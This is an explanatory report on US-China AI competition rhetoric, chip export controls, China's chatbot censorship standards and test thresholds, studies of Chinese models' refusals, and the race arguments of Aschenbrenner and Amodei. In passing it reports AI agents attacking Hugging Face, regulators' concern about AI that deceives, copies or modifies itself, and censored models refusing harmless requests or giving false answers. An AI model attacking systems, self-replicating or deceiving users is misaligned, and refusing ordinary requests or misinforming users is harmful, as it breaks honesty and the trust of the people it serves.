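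Race rhetoric can also do damage within a country, even if the rival never responds. Zuckerberg's argument against restrictions on facial recognition would have worked just as well in the Senate if no Chinese company had been close to catching up. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says people used talk of competition with China to resist both stronger regulation and calls for slower development. In China, such talk can weaken advocates of caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

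These examples make the mechanism believable, but they are anecdotes and cannot show how much less careful anyone became. It is also hard to separate the effect of the word "race" from that of the spending and restrictions that came with it.

Many people reply that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, saying that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, with companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead. The State Council could recognize AI as a field of international competition without American journalists describing it as one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) repeats the warning about race rhetoric but says that a race had long been under way in practice. A Hoover Institution paper describes a severe security dilemma between the two countries, in which each side's efforts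 to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Mistrust makes such a dilemma worse, but describing the competition differently would not end it.

CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted an AI arms race but did not expect a single contest between the United States and China. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the combustion engine than a weapon, so there would be many contests, with no clear line between civilian and military uses. By 2025 this view was close to the scholarly consensus. Hatz reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and found that researchers tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, although they accept that one could develop in military AI.

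A Lowy Institute commentary uses nuclear weapons to explain why the word "race" matters. Getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had done so. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. AI is a race in the strong sense only if the first country to reach some level of capability gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist it. The 2013 model assumes such an advantage, but the Chinese plan does not describe one. So the reply refutes the idea that rhetoric invented the rivalry, but it does not show that being first would bring a decisive advantage.

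China's aims may also have changed since 2017. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh looked at the question again in 2025 and found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the view that Beijing was in a race to AGI.

### From a commission to chip controls

The race framing became official advice in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." According to Transformer, it called for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and AI companies. It also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

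Several of the commission's members came from the industry that stood to gain from the spending. This is a reason to check its claims about China, but it doesn't prove them false. The commission's advice on equipment also targeted a real weakness, since China's State Council had itself named high-end chips as one.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department said that China used such technology to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. A department official cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 and accused it of using its computing power to track its own citizens. The American case for the controls now included both the 2017 plan and the surveillance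 that Beraja and his co-authors were studying.

AGI was not among these stated reasons. Transformer says the policy was partly driven by a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. It names Jason Matheny among the people behind the controls. He had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2013 model, and had later worked at the commission. His career makes it plausible that ideas about a race to AGI reached the White House. But Transformer also says senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. The military and surveillance reasons were enough on their own to explain the decision.

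The 2013 model suggests why people who worry about a race could disagree about such controls. When both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, give a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 per cent probability of disaster. If controls increase the lead to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 20 per cent. If the controls also raise the enmity to 1, the safety level drops to 0.4 and the probability of disaster rises to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale. Anyone who supports the controls on safety grounds has to believe that they would increase the lead over China by a larger proportion than they would increase the enmity.

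## How China has tried to keep chatbots politically obedient since 2023

Five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese regulators finished rules on "deep synthesis", their term for software-generated text, images, sound and video. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, points out that the rules technically covered most of what ChatGPT could do, although their drafters had mainly worried about deepfakes. By February 2023 China was blocking ChatGPT, which was easy because the Great Firewall already kept out foreign websites. But Chinese companies wanted their own chatbots, which would serve Chinese citizens from inside the firewall.

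### Why a chatbot is harder to censor than a website

Website censors can delete a post after it appears. A chatbot writes its answer when somebody asks and shows it to that one person within seconds, before a human censor could read it. It may also answer the same question differently the next time.

No censor has approved everything a language model learned from, because developers train these models on more text than anyone could read. If a model has picked up a forbidden fact, its developers have to retrain it or train it further to avoid the subject, since it does not store the text as pages that someone could remove.

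Training models only on Chinese text would not solve the problem. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left gaps in Chinese-language data, for example about protests. Foreign text fills those gaps but also introduces material the censors had kept out.

In other respects a chatbot is easier to control. Millions of people can write what appears on a website, but a chatbot's answers all come from a model owned by a company that the government can punish. Talking to a chatbot also doesn't connect the user with other people. If the website censors cared most about stopping people from organising, a subversive answer that one person reads alone should worry them less than a public post. If that person shares a screenshot of the answer, censors can use the methods they already apply to other posts.

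A company can censor a chatbot when it chooses the training text, trains the model further, receives a question or sends an answer. It can also act against the user. When Pan and Xu manually tested some Chinese services, they found censorship of single answers, whole conversations and accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes suggested changing the subject and then erased the conversation from the user's history. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) calls compliance with the censorship rules a "unique and complex challenge".

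### A strict draft and a softer law

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. They required AI output to reflect "the core values of socialism" and contain nothing that subverted state power, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese media. Zhang Xiaogang, a computer engineer in Australia, complained that this amounted to making AI join the Party first, and expected the rules to hold back innovation. The idea had a precedent in 2022, when Huang Chuxin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed that the Party extend its old principle of controlling the media to data.

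The draft also required the training data and output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan thought chatbots might never be able to meet that requirement. Language models often produce false statements, so enforcing the rule literally would have kept all of them off the market.

On 30 May 2023, while the draft was under discussion, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. The official summary included a call to protect political security and improve the security governance of internet data and AI, but it did not specify whether the leaders meant chatbots, deepfakes or something else.

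The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July and took effect on 15 August 2023. Sheehan describes them as significantly less restrictive than the draft, but they kept its core political requirements. Article 4, as Pan and Xu quote it, requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before the public can use any service that might shape public opinion or have "the capacity for social mobilization".

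Regulators had used almost the same words in 2021, in rules on the algorithms that choose what appears in people's news feeds. Sheehan traces those rules to a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's apps, which used software to decide which news people read. The 2021 rules set up a registry in which companies describe how they train their algorithms, and the CAC reused it for chatbots. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed the filing. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

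### How the standards define obedience

Article 4 sets no measurable test of a model's obedience. In February 2024 TC260, a committee of the national standards body, supplied numerical thresholds in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with the same title and main thresholds, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, considers it unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

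Both documents list the same 31 risks, many of which also concern European regulators. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, starting with incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. They also include terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for uses such as medicine.

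Before collecting data, a company samples each source, such as a website, a supplier or an existing dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It repeats the check on the data it has collected, then filters everything with keywords, human spot checks and models that classify text. The company may use foreign data, which in Chinese usage includes data from Taiwan and Hong Kong, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, in a ratio the standard does not specify.

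The 2024 document also barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read strictly, this would exclude Chinese-language Wikipedia. The 2025 standard's chapter on training data has no such clause. CSET translated a draft of the Standardization Administration of China's companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but noted that it had not found a public copy of the final text.

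To check its work, a company needs a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which it updates every week, and three banks of test questions, which it updates every month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out the 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the last has at least 500 that it should answer. The company then has to reach these results:

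| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of them |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

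Because of the requirement in the last row, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The questions a model has to answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than refusing.

The thresholds for training data also allow a lot of banned material to remain. In a collection of a billion documents, 2 per cent is 20 million. Some of those would contain pornography or libel rather than politics, but a model can learn a historical fact from far fewer documents.

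The 90 per cent applies to what the model itself produces, before any filter on the finished service. Suppose a million people each ask a question as provocative as those in the test bank. The number of unacceptable answers that reach users is

prompts × (1 − pass rate) × (1 − share of bad answers that the filter catches)

If users asked a million politically sensitive questions, a model with the minimum pass rate of 90 per cent would give 100,000 unacceptable answers, and one with a pass rate of 98 per cent would give 20,000. A filter that caught 95 per cent of these, an invented figure, would cut the number users saw to 5,000 and 1,000 respectively. Nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask such questions. The standard also allows a model to wrongly refuse 5 per cent of legitimate questions about China, or 50,000 in every million.

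The pass rate also covers more than political obedience. A main bank of 2,000 questions needs at least 50 on each of the eight risks under socialist core values, so subversion, national security and separatism together could account for as few as 150. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 75 of these questions. Because the test allows 100 failures, a model could in theory fail all of them and still pass. The separate refusal test would probably catch such a model, and the CAC might too. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that specialised CAC teams were auditing models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. In practice, the regulator's standard may be much stricter than the published minimum.

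Companies write the test questions themselves, and the 2024 document lets them mark the results too. But the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters have to sign the assessment, so the authorities know who is responsible. The same document told companies to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set these limits. It also extends the controls to models that run on a user's own device, which must carry a keyword library and keep safety logs.

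From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. In a public account quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

The most recent rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, deal with AI services that imitate human companionship. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as that date approached. A bank of 2,000 separate questions is a poor test of a companion that talks to the same person for months, because its influence may build up over many conversations that each look harmless.

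### What the models answer

In 2026, Pan and Xu published the most detailed comparison of Chinese and foreign models. Jennifer Pan was one of the three researchers behind the earlier studies of website censorship. They tested four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (three of OpenAI's GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, individual Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. With few exceptions, they asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

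In Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60 per cent, which leaves out ChatGLM. ChatGLM's developers released the version in the study before the Interim Measures took effect, so its low rate might be a sign that the rules made later models refuse more often. It might also reflect ChatGLM's academic origins, and one model is not enough evidence to tell.

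When the Chinese models answered, their responses tended to be shorter, and some were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship by stating that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the firewall. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 per cent of the time, but the rates for Baichuan and ChatGLM were roughly 8 per cent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent.

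Part of the gap could have come from the training data rather than a decision to censor. To check, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so lower capability is unlikely to explain it. Both results fit deliberate censorship by companies that have to obey the rules. Pan and Xu do not claim proof, because they only observed the models and could not vary the rules.

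The study has other limits. Pan and Xu compiled its questions in June 2023, and the only Chinese model from 2025 that they tested was DeepSeek. They accessed the models through developer interfaces, so the results may miss filters built into the apps that ordinary users see.

Censorship of this kind is harder to notice than a missing web page, because the user nearly always gets some reply. Pan and Xu expect it to affect people who know little about politics more than those who already know the censored information. It can also block harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao.

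### An American test of "adversary AI"

On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It mostly covered ability, cost and security, but also politics. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this result came from a set of politically sensitive questions.

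According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated misleading Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. Even in Chinese, 88 per cent of its answers did not repeat them, although the questions were chosen because they were sensitive. Some of those answers may have been refusals or evasions, so the figure does not show how often the model answered candidly.

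Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a contest, calling it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluding that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated the "adversary" label and linked the work to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow the state's line. CAISI lists advancing American leadership in AI among its purposes, so it has an interest in the outcome.

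That interest is a reason to check the findings against other work. On politics, they match Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese models are more heavily censored. CAISI has also published results that do little to promote American products. In December 2025 it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers matched about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Those figures come from an expanded set of questions and cannot be compared with the DeepSeek rates, but they suggest that Moonshot's controls fall mainly on Chinese speakers, as one would expect from a company whose regulator worries about public opinion at home.

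American officials cite such findings to warn other countries against Chinese AI. The findings are also some evidence against the claim that AI endangers the Party, because they show that Chinese companies get their models to follow the official line much of the time.

### Does Beijing think AI threatens its rule?

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was taking "extraordinary steps" because it was concerned AI could threaten Party rule. The newspaper described chatbots as a particular problem because their answers might lead people to question the Party. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quoted the article's opening sentences, and a Slashdot post with the same title quoted a longer extract.

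As evidence, the Journal reported that companies must train chatbots on filtered data and ensure they pass an ideological test. It also reported that officials had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months. The government had added AI to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi had spoken of "unprecedented risks".

This evidence shows that officials take AI seriously as a source of trouble, but most of it does not show that they fear for the regime's survival. Listing AI beside earthquakes in an emergency plan proves little about politics, because earthquakes kill people without threatening one-party rule. The 960,000 items are not broken down by type, and "harmful" content in Chinese rules includes pornography and fraud as well as dissent. The national standard that Beijing formalised in November 2025 had the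 same pass rates as in February 2024, so it was not a sudden tightening.

The ideological test, Article 4 and the meeting of May 2023 are better evidence, since all three connect AI to the safety of the political system. Yet the Party has censored every medium it has dealt with, including newspapers and the internet, while promoting most of them. Censoring chatbots shows that it regards them as another medium to control, but not that the leaders see AI as more dangerous to them than the internet was.

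A frightened government would also have been unlikely to relax the 2023 draft. The CAC put building a Chinese chatbot industry ahead of a truthfulness rule that chatbots could not meet. The Journal's own sources, people familiar with the government's thinking, said officials did not want to regulate so much that China fell behind the United States. This evidence suggests that Beijing worries about what chatbots tell people but still wants more of them. That gives little support to Tegmark's expectation that a desire for control would hold Beijing back, although he was talking about AGI, not chatbots.

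### Cowen's argument about Western ideas

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the censors are focusing on the wrong thing. In a column for the Free Press, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (2025), he argued that Chinese models "think like Westerners" because developers train the leading models mainly on Western text. In his view, the models absorb Western ideas of what counts as a good argument or a hard question. He considered it highly likely that DeepSeek had learned partly from the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, and that the makers of Manus, a Chinese AI agent, had built it on Anthropic's Claude.

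Censoring a few subjects leaves all of that in place. Cowen expects everyone's thinking to become gradually more Western and American as Chinese companies, ministries and the Party itself come to rely on such models, but he does not predict that the Party will fall.

Some of the evidence supports him. The national standard permits foreign training data without limiting its share. Pan and Xu found that Chinese and American models behaved much more alike on less sensitive questions. None of the 31 risks concerns styles of reasoning, so a model could pass every test while approaching law, business or family life as an American would.

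Chinese state propaganda also influences foreign chatbots. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that traced such propaganda into CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use to train language models. Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the time.

Pan and Xu cite related work showing that the Chinese government's positions in training data affect models' answers. If state media can influence American models, the text that all these models share is less purely Western than Cowen supposes.

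A bigger difficulty is that Cowen sets aside questions about Chinese politics, where he accepts that the models differ, and those are the questions on which the Party most needs obedience. An official can reason like a management consultant and still use that reasoning to run a one-party state. The Party took its founding doctrine from a German philosopher and has accepted Western science and business methods for decades. Cowen's prediction may still come true over a generation, but so far it rests on the origins of the models. He does not measure whether using them changes what Chinese people or officials believe.

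### What control costs

Other observers think that control is working without seriously holding back Chinese AI. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* notes that Chinese models have taken top places on AI leaderboards and that apps using them are among the most popular in the world. Zhang's 2023 warning that political rules would stifle innovation looks too strong in hindsight.

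The results in CAISI (2026) put a rough upper limit of eight months on any delay that censorship has caused in Chinese AI. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the best American ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. V4 was also cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. American restrictions on advanced chips probably account for some of the gap. A delay of eight months would matter little to a government that wants useful products and quiet citizens, but it would matter a great deal to one that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest.

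The estimate covers coding, science, mathematics and similar skills, so it leaves out other harms. Chinese users get refusals and false answers, and occasionally miss out on a travel tip. The Party could find out a good deal about what worries people from the questions they ask chatbots, but users will learn not to ask questions that could get them suspended, which creates a new form of the dictator's dilemma. Yang's work on censorship software suggests that the Party would lose the most information in a crisis.

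The Journal's report warned that political controls could make it harder for Chinese models to keep up as AI systems grow more sophisticated. The existing tests score the text a model produces but don't cover the actions of AI agents. In 2024, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no pass rate and required no question bank for those risks.

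## The case for a democratic lead over China, from 2024

*Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, defends in detail the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. It argues that the United States and its allies must build it before China does. That October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a strategy for doing so, and in November a commission that advises Congress called for a national programme.

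### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

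He thinks superintelligence could create a lead of that size very quickly. Billions of automated scientists, working day and night, would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. The arithmetic is roughly:

military lead = lead in AI × how much faster research goes

If a century of progress took ten years, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary military progress, a gap like the one between the two sides in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner expects such a lead to be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch. If AI improves itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

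In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete in AI, though many people believed export controls had put it out of contention. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and the best Chinese AI chip cost perhaps two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. He also said American companies guarded their work so badly that China could steal their methods or even the finished model.

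He considered that the Party might decide AI threatened its rule and stifle it with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it". He expected China's leaders to join the race once they saw that falling behind would weaken China's national power. Kendra Schaefer similarly thinks Beijing's fear of losing political control will not hold it back.

Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Party intends, so he judges it by its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and its aim of taking Taiwan. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and, at home, would have police and soldiers who never disobey. He prefers democracy because it can discover and correct its mistakes, not because he thinks America has the right values. He says he does not know what the right values are.

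The last part of the argument is about safety. Developers may need to delay for six months at a critical moment, or spend much of their computing power on alignment. A country that is two years ahead can do this without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner expects a country with a two-month lead to rush ahead for fear of its rival.

### What he would do with the lead

Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would fail because countries would have too much to gain by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the whole competition by cheating.

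He would therefore wait until it was clear the United States would win, and then offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power and American military strength backed the rules.

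This ending fits badly with the rest of the argument, which starts from the danger of permanent dictatorship. A promise not to interfere would leave the Party in power and might guarantee its rule permanently, although without a superintelligence of its own. Beijing would also have to trust a promise from a country that could by then disarm it. Aschenbrenner expects a "tremendous" incentive to strike first, before the leader pulls away, so China might attack before the offer is made.

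### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about the good that AI could do, but he was less hopeful about politics than about medicine. He saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI would favour democracy, and pointed out that American policymakers had been wrong to expect trade to liberalise China. If anything, he thought AI would help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance, and democracies would have to work to shift the advantage to their side.

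Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the other benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

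Amodei also hoped that AI controlled by democracies would weaken dictatorships from within. The coalition might offer people everywhere information and AI services that their governments could not block or monitor. He argued that repressive governments survive partly by preventing people from realising how many others share their discontent. He cited Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to rally people against a dictator. Amodei imagined a superhuman AI version of Popović "in everyone's pocket".

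Amodei's theory is better than Clinton's in one respect. Clinton expected free communication to make people demand freedom, whereas the adviser Amodei imagines would help them organise, which is what Chinese censors work hardest to prevent. But the adviser would have to get past those censors, and Amodei does not explain how. China easily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. A service that nobody could block would need access to phones and networks that the Party controls, and giving smarter answers would not secure that access.

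If democracies intend to use AI to weaken one-party rule, the threat to the Party comes from American AI. Holding back AI development at home would not protect China's leaders from that threat and might leave them more exposed. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference would reduce the Party's fear of American AI if Beijing believed the offer.

Tegmark says in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also uses the term "entente", and that others privately call the strategy "crush China". He argues that the strategy is against American security interests, regardless of its ethics, because he thinks whoever builds AGI first will lose control of it.

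### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government create "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the idea of a race with China had taken hold in the United States. Sam Altman had applied the same metaphor to China in 2017.

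The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. The case for a race to AGI likewise needs evidence that the other side is racing too, but the recommendation sets an American goal without establishing that China shares it. China's 2017 plan did not mention AGI, and Rendall and his co-authors concluded in 2026 that China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

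Aschenbrenner expected China to start late and catch up fast, so someone who accepts his argument could still support the programme. But that is a reason to prepare for a possible race, and a crash programme could help start one.

### DeepSeek and the case for chip controls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 per cent, and some people wondered whether export controls still made sense. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than ever.

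He estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of perhaps four each year, so a cheaper model was in line with the trend. Companies had always spent such savings on training still better models, he argued, because those models were worth so much. The number of chips a country had would therefore continue to limit what it could build.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth roughly a billion dollars. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide 10 billion or 100 billion.

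He described two possible worlds. If China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead because it could direct more talent to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If the controls kept the chips out, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, "at least temporarily". He was unsure that this lead would last, but thought AI systems that help to build better AI might make it durable. He said the aim was to deny China military dominance, not the medical or scientific benefits of AI.

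### How his position changed in 2026

American policy then moved away from what Amodei wanted. In January 2026 the US government was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In an interview at Davos, he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the comparison and opposed selling China any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within the few years China would need to catch up in advanced chipmaking. He also went further than before on how to treat autocracies, writing that democratic intelligence services should use AI to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. He raised the idea that autocracy might be unacceptable once powerful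 AI exists.

In the same essay, Amodei was also more worried about the democracies. He ranked the Party first among those who might use AI to seize or keep power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He completely ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and called for great caution with autonomous weapons.

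Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that political institutions were moving far too slowly to keep up. In September, he called for slower improvement in what AI models can do in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving similarly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

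Amodei did not want to stop developing AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This was a change from 2024, when he had wanted the coalition to develop AI quickly. He now valued a lead partly because it would allow time to be careful, as Aschenbrenner had from the start.

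His position on chips hardly changed. He still wanted tighter controls, along with better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. In 2025 he justified the controls as a way to prevent Chinese military dominance. By September 2026 he also argued that they would let American companies slow down without being overtaken.

The chip controls and crackdown on distillation that Amodei proposed would also help his company, Anthropic, by holding back its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A common limit on the pace of AI development might help the leading company stay ahead, but Anthropic would also have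 to delay products it could sell. Amodei's commercial interest in such a limit is therefore less clear than his interest in chip controls.

### Can the lead last?

Amodei judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. CAISI put the gap at about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The two estimates used different methods, but there is no clear sign that the American lead grew in those fifteen months. It is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

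The United States has spent more on AI than China. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* cites an estimate of almost $286 billion in private American AI investment in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion reported for China. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs, so the real ratio is smaller. But if that much extra spending produced a lead of only eight months, extending it to two years could be very expensive, because countries that are behind can copy published methods, distil the leader's models or steal them. Five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and that spending may still widen the American lead.

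Supporters of export controls reply that nobody has applied them properly. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. He called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap (Chhabra 2025). This may be right, but a strategy that depends on strict controls has to survive changes of president, and the Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China in return for a 25 per cent fee.

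The coalition also looks weaker than the one Amodei described. CEPA's *Pax Silica* examines an American-led group of countries formed to secure the AI supply chain. Canada and the European Union, which had both quarrelled with Washington, were missing. Pablo Chavez, a security specialist quoted there, called the arrangement "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". Allies have less reason to give up Chinese customers if American companies can keep theirs.

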